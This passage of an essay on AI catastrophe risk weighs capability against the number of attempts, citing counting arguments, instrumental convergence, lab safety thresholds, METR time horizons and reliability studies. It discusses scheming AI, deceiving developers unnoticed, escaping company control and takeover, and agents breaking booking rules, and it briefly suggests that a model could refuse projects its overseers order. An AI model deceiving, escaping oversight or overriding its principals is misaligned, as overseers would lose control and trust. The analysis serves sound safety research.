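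This is consistent with Shah and colleagues, who count only short series of outputs as mistakes. They class slow harms as structural risks, which they also leave out of their plan because addressing them usually requires new rules and institutions.

### Does a hard enough goal make a plan dangerous?

The steps of a successful plan fit together in a way that random errors rarely do. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) argues that the danger lies in the plans themselves. He considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anybody could write down, with shorter ones more likely to be drawn. We know only that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain that runs faster than the original. Bensinger claims that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

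He reasons that any plan for something so difficult would usually involve acquiring enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. The plan would also be more likely to succeed if it included gathering as many resources as possible and removing potential threats. Human bodies, and the food, water and air that people need, are resources. People are a potential threat because they might build a rival AI with a different plan. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources.

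Nobody chooses plans at random, so Bensinger also needs to claim that current methods will produce AI whose plans resemble random ones more than they resemble the plans of brilliant humans. He concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation of an AI's plans. He argues that we trust most plans because they are too weak to do much damage or because they come from human minds, and he expects neither reason to apply to the plans of powerful AI.

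A commenter agreed that such a plan would be disastrous, but mainly because a short plan for a very hard task would probably be an instruction like "run this program and do what it says", where the program is an extremely powerful AI. If so, the argument seems circular, because the danger comes from an AI contained in the plan. The commenter also doubted that such a strange collection of plans could tell us much about AI in practice. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation, since most short plans that succeed at hard tasks would still kill us. He also thought that his version makes it clearer why it isn't enough to have people carry out a plan the AI recommends, since dangerous actions are dangerous whoever performs them.

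This last point holds for any judge who approves a plan without understanding it, but it does not show that the plans an AI actually proposes would be dangerous. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on instrumental convergence, makes this criticism in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). He argues that to predict a bad outcome, we have to say something about how an AI tends to choose among plans, and that facts about the set of possible plans are not enough. He does not claim that powerful AI will be safe.

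The fear that AI will disempower humanity depends on a strong version of instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. Resources are useful for almost any goal, but that doesn't show that a system would pursue them until nothing was left for people.

The random-plan claim is a *counting argument*, an inference that something is likely because most of the possibilities are of that kind. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments to the creationist claim that evolution could never have found a useful protein because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins do anything useful. This leaves out natural selection, which keeps small improvements and builds on them, and the fact that things that work tend to resemble other things that work. For example,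 the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution can get from one to the other fairly easily.

Gyges makes the same two objections to counting possible AI minds. Developers start from existing systems rather than picking a mind at random, and they train those systems on huge amounts of human writing, which contains a lot of information about what people want. Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster, especially if they misjudged how large a step they had taken, but denies that the number of bad possibilities makes disaster inevitable.

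*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) had already criticised a similar argument about scheming. According to that argument, there are many more ways for an AI to be a schemer than to be well-behaved, because a schemer could have almost any goal while a well-behaved AI must have good intentions. The same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to fail on anything outside their training examples, because there are far more ways to fit the examples and get everything else wrong than to fit them and get the rest right. Yet trained networks often do well on new cases, because training favours some solutions over others.

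Some defenders answer that the critics need a reason to expect training to favour good outcomes. This is fair, since a process that isn't random can still be biased towards harm. The criticism shows only that we cannot find the probability of disaster by counting. Counting would also have failed in the earlier worked example of harmful and good candidates, where the share of harmful actions depended on what the generator proposed and what the judge accepted. The random-plan argument assumes a generator that treats all plans of the same length alike, and no real AI system does that.

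The Navier–Stokes search is a small piece of evidence about real generators, because it shows that some extremely hard goals have solutions that require no power over anyone. Kasirzadeh recounts a thought experiment attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, takes over the earth's resources to build more computers. OpenAI's agents solved a similarly famous problem with the computers they had. However, the agents were under guard, and the result does not refute Bensinger, whose claim concerns goals that require large changes to the physical world.

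Even if Bensinger is right, his argument supports the capability view more than the idea that danger comes from many attempts, because the first successful plan would be fatal.

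## Is capability or the number of attempts the better guide to danger?

Defenders of the capability view mostly worry about harm that an AI causes on purpose. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training Powerful AI*, Barnett and Gillen (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider AI that could carry out a scientific project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. They argue that such an AI, built with current methods, would probably pursue goals nobody intended, and that the result would be catastrophic.

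Barnett and Gillen consider tasks such as curing cancer, for which nobody can write out every step as they could for baking a cake. Developers can only describe the result they want, so the system has to work out how to achieve it and overcome obstacles unlike any it met in training. Barnett and Gillen infer that it must choose its actions based on their expected results, which makes it goal-directed. It also has to learn new facts and skills during the project, so it may become somewhat different from the system its developers tested.

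Developers shape today's models by rewarding good behaviour. Many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training, so Barnett and Gillen expect the system to end up with a goal that its developers did not choose. This is partly a counting argument, so it faces the earlier objection that training favours some solutions over others. Barnett and Gillen also doubt that people could control such a system while still getting useful work out of it.

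The skill needed for the project would then be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the system was not superintelligent. By contrast, Barnett and Gillen think an AI that writes relatively simple code can be useful and safe, because that work doesn't require the same abilities. The number of attempts is a secondary factor. A system doing years' worth of human work would have many opportunities to take an irreversible action, and its developers could not foresee everything it would encounter.

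### Does skill bring goals with it?

A system might be able to pursue a goal without having any lasting goal of its own. Gillen discussed this in a later exchange on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. He had once thought that language models were fairly safe because they mostly imitate human writing, and that the danger came from reinforcement learning. He changed his mind because he came to believe that any system capable of superhuman research must be goal-directed, however its developers trained it.

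A commenter distinguished systems that pursue one fixed goal in every situation from systems that can pursue goals but whose goal, if any, depends on the situation. The commenter thought that great skill implied only the second kind, which seemed much less dangerous. Gillen replied that the second kind is unstable. For example, a person who stops working whenever they see ice cream gets less done, notices this and tries to change. He expects a capable AI to remove its inconsistencies in the same way.

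The person in this example already has long-term plans that the ice cream disrupts. An AI that works on one project at a time may have nothing comparable to protect once the project ends. Gillen holds that competent research requires at least some long-term goals, but a goal that lasts for one project is different from a permanent one.

Barnett and Gillen list the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among their examples of large scientific efforts. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search, described earlier, also ended in a proof and did no known harm. That is some evidence against the claim that skill at such work brings disaster. But OpenAI kept those agents isolated, and proving a theorem involves less varied obstacles than curing cancer, which would require laboratories, patients and money.

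### Why risk might rise with capability

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several separate effects. More capable systems may do more of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read, which makes them more likely to deceive their developers without anyone noticing. People will also use them more, give them wider permissions and check their work less. Finally, an AI would need considerable skill to undermine safety research unnoticed, more to escape from its company's control, and more still to outcompete humanity after escaping.

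The post gives rough guesses of the risk from AI at a company that takes no special precautions against hidden misalignment. AI that triples the speed of AI research would carry a risk as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure is 5% for AI that makes research ten times faster, and 25%, a hundred times the first figure, for AI that is barely able to do all of the research without people.

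These are one author's very uncertain guesses, and they do not separate capability from use, because the author assumes that more capable systems will also have the permissions and workload that companies are expected to give them. The same reasoning would lead to a lower figure if a company gave the strongest model only a few small jobs and watched each one. People who treat capability as the better guide to danger often assume that more skilled systems will also make more attempts and have more reach.

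### How thresholds work

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the capability view in their safety frameworks, the policies for handling dangerous models. Each company sets thresholds for abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons or automating AI research, and tests new models for these abilities. If a model reaches a threshold, or the company cannot rule out that it has, the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

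A threshold of this kind doesn't depend on how many people use the model. This makes sense for biological weapons, because even one user with enough help might do unacceptable harm. It works less well for accidents. If a company cuts its prices and customers make ten times as many attempts, the model is no more capable, but we should expect ten times as many accidents.

The tests also measure whether a model can do something dangerous, so testers give it a good chance to succeed, perhaps with several tries. One success in ten is enough to show that it can. But the minefield argument is about accidents, and their risk depends on how often the model fails at ordinary work and how bad the failures are. A model could therefore stay below every threshold and still damage customers' databases by mistake.

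Redwood Research discusses another test, which checks whether a model is capable enough that it might plausibly be deceiving its developers. The author expects models to reach that point well before they can do most of the damage, unless people can still read their reasoning. The test might therefore raise an alarm early, but it could still help a company decide which weaker models it can trust to monitor stronger ones.

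Governments have often used computing power as a stand-in for capability. Osogami (2025), in *Position*, describes two examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

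Osogami, a researcher at IBM, objects that much of an agent's reasoning ability now comes from the computing it does while working, which a limit on training does not cover. Limiting computing during use would not be easy either, because some models can reason with much less computing than others, an agent can save its conclusions and reuse them later, and several agents can share a problem.

### Would a dangerous AI still make stupid mistakes?

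The minefield argument would add little to the capability view if a system skilled enough to endanger the world would be too skilled to do so by accident. Whether that is true was the central question in a LessWrong discussion that began with a short post by Tim Hua. He argued that the overconfidence of early powerful AI could be an existential problem. Even without bad goals, such an AI might design a stronger successor, or some other new technology, that it wrongly believed to be safe. Examining its inner workings might not help, because the AI would not know that it was overconfident.

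One commenter, identified in the thread by the initials JG (probably Jeremy Gillen), said that fixing minor flaws in hypothetical stupid AIs was "irrelevant to x-risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He argued that an agent has to be very capable to endanger the whole world. The only way he could see an AI of roughly human intelligence doing so was by building a superintelligent one, which would take a great deal of learning from mistakes. He thought an agent that good at research would notice that it was often overconfident, and could easily correct this by lowering its confidence.

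The main reply came from a commenter with the initials FS, probably the LessWrong user faul_sname. FS thought there was about a 30% chance that the first AIs capable of dangerous things would be much worse than people at learning from their mistakes. These things included building a more capable successor, doing major biological engineering and running an infrastructure project of global importance.

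FS pointed out that the most successful people are not usually the best judges of their own accuracy. An AI might also lack the information to correct itself, because checking the facts takes a lot of resources or because people can see a pattern in the data that the AI cannot. Or it might never have tested its judgement on a subject that suddenly becomes important.

JG accepted that an AI might make poor predictions on subjects where it gets little feedback, but claimed that it would not be overconfident about everything. This narrows the disagreement between the two commenters but does little to weaken the minefield argument. Feedback is especially scarce for catastrophes, because an agent cannot cause several of them and adjust. It might learn from thousands of failed code edits exactly how far to trust its programming, but almost nothing about how far to trust its judgement that a new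 organism is harmless.

Another commenter offered humanity as a counterexample, arguing that people are capable enough to build dangerous AI but too overconfident to see that they shouldn't. JG replied that people in AI make specific mistakes but are not overconfident in general. Even if that is true, one specific mistake would be enough for a disaster.

Hua objected, more practically, that developers do not always make easy corrections. He thought current models were already overconfident. One possible cause is reinforcement learning that rewards every step of a successful run, including steps that were wrong but happened to do no harm. JG expected this to matter less once models could keep learning on the job, as people do.

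Another commenter saw an advantage in overconfidence, because an AI that overestimates its abilities is likely to fail partway through a dangerous plan, which would warn people before a more competent one succeeded. This is a reason to doubt the last premise of the minefield argument, that the disaster would come without warning. It applies better to an attempted takeover, which could fail at many stages, than to a single release of something harmful.

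FS also asked why an AI's skill at avoiding severe side effects should grow faster than its power to cause them. JG's point about self-correction is a reason to expect fewer errors, but not a reason to expect skill to grow faster than power. If power grows faster, a system can become more dangerous even as it becomes more careful.

### The incompetence gap

The LessWrong post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* extends this worry to systems far cleverer than people. Any system, however capable, has a "stretch zone" of tasks it can attempt but may well get wrong. The *incompetence gap* is the difference between what a system can start and what it can reliably control. A more capable system can attempt larger tasks, so its stretch zone shifts towards them and may come to include projects that affect everyone.

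The post's author fears that a superintelligence could kill us by accident, and expects people to be unable to recognise its errors. If an AI wanted to kill everyone, its incompetence might protect us slightly, because it could bungle the plan. The author thinks this protection would not last, since such a system would soon be easily capable of wiping out humanity. The author also expects companies to deploy AI widely while it is still improving, so it would already be doing important things before it became extremely capable.

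One reader replied that a sufficiently intelligent system would make almost no mistakes, because it could first test its plans in accurate simulations. Simulation would help only where the system understood the world well enough to simulate it. The same reader thought the first human-level AI might be a good engineer but a bad strategist, and could build a stronger AI that shared neither its goals nor ours. Even if AI's strategic skill eventually catches up with its engineering skill, a system could do irreversible harm before then.

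The level of skill that makes a system dangerous also depends on how well people defend themselves. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that AIs only moderately better than people might defeat humanity because humanity responds incompetently. If so, testing the model alone can't determine what level of skill is dangerous. A model that is harmless in a country with good computer security and alert officials might be dangerous in one without them.

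### Combining the two views

We can put capability and the number of attempts into one formula:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of a harmful error per attempt × average harm per error

Suppose customers use a new model twice as much as the old one and give it wider permissions, so that each harmful error does three times as much damage. If the error rate stays the same, expected harm rises sixfold. For expected harm to stay level, the error rate has to fall to a sixth of what it was.

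| | Old model | New model, same error rate | New model, error rate cut sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Harmful errors per attempt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Harmful errors per year | 100 | 200 | 33 |
| Average damage per error | $1,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $100,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 |

If the new model's developers announced that it made half as many harmful errors per attempt, they would be describing a real improvement, even though expected damage had tripled.

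Capability affects the number of attempts, the harm per error and the error rate. A more capable system is useful for more things, so people make more attempts with it. They also trust it with more important work, which raises the harm per error. Greater capability can raise or lower the error rate, because the system makes fewer errors on a given task but people give it harder tasks.

Suppose that the old model makes a harmful error once in 10,000 easy tasks and once in 100 hard ones, and that the new model makes such errors a tenth as often on both kinds. Only 1% of the tasks people gave the old model were hard. They trust the new model more, so half of the tasks they give it are hard.

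| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on easy tasks | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Error rate on hard tasks | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 1% | 50% |
| Overall error rate | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

The new model is better at everything, but it makes harmful errors about two and a half times as often. A company that compared the two models on a fixed set of tasks would see only the improvement. If it counted accidents instead, it would correctly see that the new model did more damage, but it might wrongly conclude that the model was worse.

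The average harm per error can also be misleading, because it may depend on events too rare to have happened yet. Suppose a model causes 100 errors a year, each costing $1,000. Its replacement causes 10 such errors a year, but its wider permissions add a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an error costing $100 million. In almost every year, the owner sees damage fall by 90%, even though expected annual damage has risen from $100,000 to $110,000.

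The risk of catastrophe should be measured by the chance that one happens at all, not by the average harm. If the number of attempts doubles, p, the chance of catastrophe on each attempt, must roughly halve to keep that overall chance the same. Capability affects p by changing both how often the system errs and how many of its errors could be catastrophic.

### When one slip is enough and when it is not

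The capability view works best for harm that requires a plan. Suppose a harmful plan has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and a system has the same chance of success at each step. If that chance is 50%, the whole plan works about once in 10¹⁵ tries. If it is 99%, the plan works on the first try about 60% of the time.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the 50-step plan works | Tries needed for an even chance of success |
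|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 800 trillion |
| 80% | 1 in 70,000 | about 49,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 194 | about 135 |
| 99% | 61% | 1 |

A moderate gain in skill therefore matters more than an enormous increase in attempts. Raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 99% helps the plan as much as tens of thousands of extra tries. Someone would also probably stop a system that had tried to take over a company's computers 100 times, so the less skilled systems in the table would never get all their tries. A real agent can repair some of its errors, which makes long plans easier than the table suggests, but repairing them also takes skill.

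This is why Barnett and Gillen don't need to say much about how often a system acts. If they are right about the system's goals, the harm requires long and difficult work, and a system either has the skill for it or does not, except in a fairly narrow range where the plan might succeed after a few dozen or a few hundred tries. The number of attempts matters mainly in that range.

When a single slip is enough to cause the damage, the system needs no skill at carrying out plans, so the number of attempts is a better guide to danger than a test of the system's best performance. Reliability still matters, because a more careful system is less likely to slip on each attempt.

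In the hardest cases, both capability and the number of attempts matter. A system needs considerable skill to design a new organism or a more powerful AI, but a single misjudgement about the safety of what it designs might be enough to cause a disaster. Capability determines whether the system can make such things, while the number of attempts and the error rate determine how likely it is to make a dangerous one. A weak model could propose a million organisms without producing one that works, whereas a stronger model might produce a thousand that work, each of which could be dangerous.

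One system's mistakes can also make a later system more dangerous. In the discussion of Hua's post, a commenter agreed with JG that an AI able to take over could probably handle its own overconfidence. But people will have used earlier AIs to prepare for that AI, perhaps to do the research meant to make it safe. A mistake by a system too weak to be dangerous itself could therefore leave a dangerous one without proper safeguards. A threshold applied to each model separately would not account for this.

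People could have the same effect by insisting on a risky plan. Another commenter expected AIs to eventually become more prudent than the humans in charge of them, who might order projects the AIs would advise against. A model's skill at recognising danger helps only if people listen to its warnings or the model can refuse.

### Limits on what a system can do and limits on what it may do

Osogami proposes regulating the sequences of actions that an agent may carry out on its own, whereas a capability threshold regulates the model. He assumes that each single action is harmless under normal conditions, because developers can identify harmful ones and leave them out. Short combinations should also be fairly safe. But nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions is safe when an agent has chosen them to work together, so he would prohibit such sequences.

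In the simplest version, regulators start by allowing only short sequences of actions and raise the limit one action at a time. Once they know that every sequence of up to 20 actions has very low risk, for example, they allow 21. They could also allow a longer sequence if it is close enough to one they already know to be safe.

Osogami's rule is practical because it needs only a record of what the agent did. Earlier methods for limiting an agent's impact require a description of its surroundings, which is easy to provide for a small game but nearly impossible for the real world. The rule applies regardless of how much computing went into the agent or who trained it. It also doesn't rely on tests, where a deceptive system might act more safely than it would in use.

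It is less clear how regulators would learn that all the shorter sequences are safe. If an agent can choose among 10 actions at each step, there are a million sequences of 6 actions and 10²⁰ of 20. Nobody can try them all, so regulators would have to reason from similar cases. An agent that asks a mentor for help has the same difficulty, because it has to recognise when a new situation differs from familiar ones in a way that matters.

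Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one action. If an agent runs a program that changes every file on a computer, that could count as one action or thousands. Counting only the call to the program would let an agent fit a long plan into a few actions, while counting every operation would soon put an ordinary programming job over the limit. Osogami makes a similar objection to limits on computing during use, where it is unclear what counts as a single run.

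Although the rule counts actions, it works better against planned harm than against slips. A limit of 20 actions would stop an agent from carrying out a 50-step plan, unless the agent could save its progress and continue in another run or hand the work to another agent. The limit would still allow a million separate runs of 20 actions each, or 20 million actions in total. If one of those actions could cause a catastrophe by itself, dividing them into short runs would not make a catastrophe less likely. Osogami's assumption that single actions are harmless excludes this case and contradicts the minefield argument's fourth premise.

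To guard against slips, a regulator would need to limit either total attempts across all copies of a system or the harm that any one attempt can do. If a company will accept a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and believes that p is at most one in a billion, it could allow 100,000 attempts a year. The bug-fixing routine described earlier makes 26,280 attempts a year for each customer, so a fourth customer would take the company over the limit.

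No company would limit how many bug fixes an agent can attempt, because an edit to a web page is very unlikely to be catastrophic. A limit on attempts makes more sense where the work itself is hazardous. A laboratory could let an agent propose any number of organisms on an isolated computer but allow it to order materials for only a few, with a specialist reviewing each of those. The laboratory would still need a capability test to find out whether the agent's designs are good enough to need a specialist's review.

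## Do more capable systems make fewer serious errors?

A newer AI model usually makes fewer mistakes than an older one on the same task. The minefield argument also depends on whether serious mistakes become rarer fast enough to offset heavier use and harder tasks. Researchers have measured ordinary failures in some detail but have far fewer figures on harmful actions.

### What a time horizon measures

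METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given reliability. METR gives agents over a hundred software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to their success rates. The usual reliability level is 50%. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months at this level in November 2026.

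A model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. METR uses the 50% level because it is the easiest to estimate, but few people would give important work to an agent that fails half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. METR had too few tasks to reliably measure horizons at 95% success.

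The figures also depend on METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however it treated the human times. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

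Work inside companies seems to be harder for agents than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' general capability scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. One objection Naam answers is that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate even if the agents did nothing wrong.

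Success also varies a lot with the type of work, which a single time horizon doesn't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the software that runs a finished model.

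### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to other success rates. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, where a minute means the amount of work a person would do in that time. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

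2^(−t/T)

With a T of 27 hours, the agent has about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour of work. It succeeds on half of 27-hour tasks and a quarter of 54-hour tasks. A 99% success rate limits it to tasks of about 23 minutes. Cutting the failure rate by another factor of ten shortens the tasks by about the same factor, so a 99.9% success rate limits it to just over two minutes.

We would expect a constant rate if a long task consists of many small steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole task. As Ord points out, this would mean that agents are not very good at recovering from their own mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with failed runs by a newer model, and found that the newer one was much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the same action. Agents still struggled when they had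 no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

If the model is right, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord estimated this lag at roughly four years, because horizons were then doubling every seven months. At the current rate the lag would be about 22 months, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take another year.

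The formula fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of early 2025, it predicted an 80% horizon about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which was within the margin of error. The formula fitted human results less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so at a constant rate they should have completed only about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

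Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. In Hamilton's version, the chance of success is 2^(−(t/T)^k). This is the same as Ord's formula when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

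A lower k means better results on very long tasks but worse results on short ones. The table shows the difference for an agent with a 27-hour horizon.

| Success rate needed | Longest task if the failure rate is constant | Longest task if k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

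The bottom rows are too uncertain to take literally. Hamilton also tried the type of curve that METR uses, which fitted slightly better, and it gave a 99% horizon 20 times as long as his own curve did. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain". Yet an employer who wants to leave an agent alone with a customer database needs estimates for success rates of at least 99%.

### Does an agent become safer as it works?

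Hamilton's curve would weaken the minefield argument's second premise within a single job if it described what happens during that job. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish that it does, however precisely METR measures them.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of some tasks and a 1% chance in each hour of others, with equal numbers of both. Its average failure rate in the first hour is 5.5%. By the 21st hour, the rate among runs still going has fallen to 2.2%, although the hourly failure rate for each task never changed. The same effect makes deployments of unequal risk look safer over time.

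Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts at ten-hour tasks. If all the tasks are equally hard, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the other half, both runs will succeed half the time. Agreement between runs therefore shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

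Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Once Zhao allowed for this similarity between runs, no model's failure rate clearly fell during a task. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the rate appeared to rise. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

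These results rest on assumptions that METR's data cannot test, mainly that a ten-hour task differs from a five-hour task only in length. Human time may also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Researchers would have to vary the length of a single task to find out. Until they do, there is no good reason to think that an agent becomes more likely or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

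The agreement between runs is useful because, if an agent nearly always gets the same result on the same task, a trial run in a sandbox is a good guide to what will happen when it does the task for real.

None of these results measure harm. METR uses tasks that a computer can score automatically, and a failure usually means a program that doesn't work. If an agent fails half of its tasks and one failure in 10,000 harms somebody, it causes harm through failure once in 20,000 tasks. It can also do harm while succeeding. The 23 minutes in the table are therefore not a limit on how long the agent can work safely. Such a limit would be too strict for harmless work, and even a 1% failure rate may be far too high for dangerous work.

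### Reliability apart from capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately from average success rate. Its approach comes from fields such as aviation, where American regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

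The models worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated airline customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They ran every task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, with data in a different format, and with tools that failed a fifth of the time.

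The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p here is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or in none scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Every model did poorly on this measure. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to approach a task.

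Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. The agents handled broken tools well but could fail when someone merely reworded the instructions. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse.

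The consistency scores make progress look worse than it is. An old model that fails a hard task five times out of five is perfectly consistent. If its successor succeeds in two of five attempts, the score drops from 1 to 0.04, although most users would prefer the successor. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so enough capability would eliminate inconsistency on any fixed set of tasks. Inconsistency would return as soon as people moved on to harder tasks.

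Newer models improved much more on harmful behaviour than on consistency. For the airline tasks, the researchers used a language model to check the full record of each run for rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission or failing to check a customer's identity, and to grade each one as low, medium or high in severity. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and each company's most capable models did best. Most violations were of low or medium severity, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

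This is the most direct evidence that more capable systems make fewer serious errors, but the test is small, with only 130 runs per model (five runs of each of 26 tasks). A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of a severe violation in each run would have an 88% chance of committing none in the whole test. The judge was also a language model and could make mistakes.

The version of the study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning corrects an error in how an earlier draft calculated consistency, and reaches the same general conclusion, that reliability has lagged behind capability. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter standards for agents that work alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but not if its output takes effect immediately.

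### Systematic and erratic errors

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent beings are less coherent, meaning their behaviour is harder to explain by a single goal. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. To test it, he asked one group of people to rank various AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured only impressions, and people may notice more contradictions in those they know more about.

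Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the researchers. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts. If the right answer is A and the model picks B every time, its error is systematic. If it wanders between B, C and D, its error is erratic. In statistics these are called bias and variance, and

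error = bias² + variance

The researchers call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The experiments tested models on science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how they would behave in situations relevant to safety, such as when someone wants to switch them off. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. In all settings, a larger share of a model's errors were erratic when it reasoned for longer or took more actions.

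Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. The researchers therefore compared a model's longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were more erratic, though about equally accurate. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, but the comparison doesn't prove that length causes the errors, because a model may take longer when it has already made a mistake.

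In tests of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also less erratic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the erratic share of errors stayed the same or rose with model size, although this trend was noisy.

The erratic share of a model's errors can rise even as the number of erratic errors falls. Suppose a small model makes 40 systematic and 40 erratic errors on a set of questions, and a large one makes 5 systematic and 15 erratic errors. The erratic share is 75% for the large model, up from 50% for the small one, but the number of erratic errors is less than half as large. Someone who read only that larger models are "more incoherent" might wrongly conclude that they are more dangerous.

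Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently. If so, the minefield argument would describe the danger better than the fear of an AI with plans of its own. But this conclusion is hard to draw from their tests. A system with a hidden goal would have no reason to answer science questions wrongly, so its bias on those questions would reveal nothing about the goal. On the open-ended safety questions, they measured how much the meaning of the answers varied, but a person can give a different answer each time and still want the same thing. A few consistent errors that all served a single plan could matter more than many erratic ones. The models tested were also far weaker than today's best, and extending a noisy trend to much stronger systems is a guess.

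The distinction between erratic and systematic errors is still useful for the minefield argument. Erratic errors fit the formula for independent attempts, in which each run carries the same risk regardless of earlier results, so ten safe runs don't guarantee that the eleventh will be safe. A systematic error affects every copy of the model in the same situation, but one good test can reveal it. The high agreement between runs in METR's data doesn't contradict the finding about erratic errors, because tasks on which every run succeeded also count as agreement.

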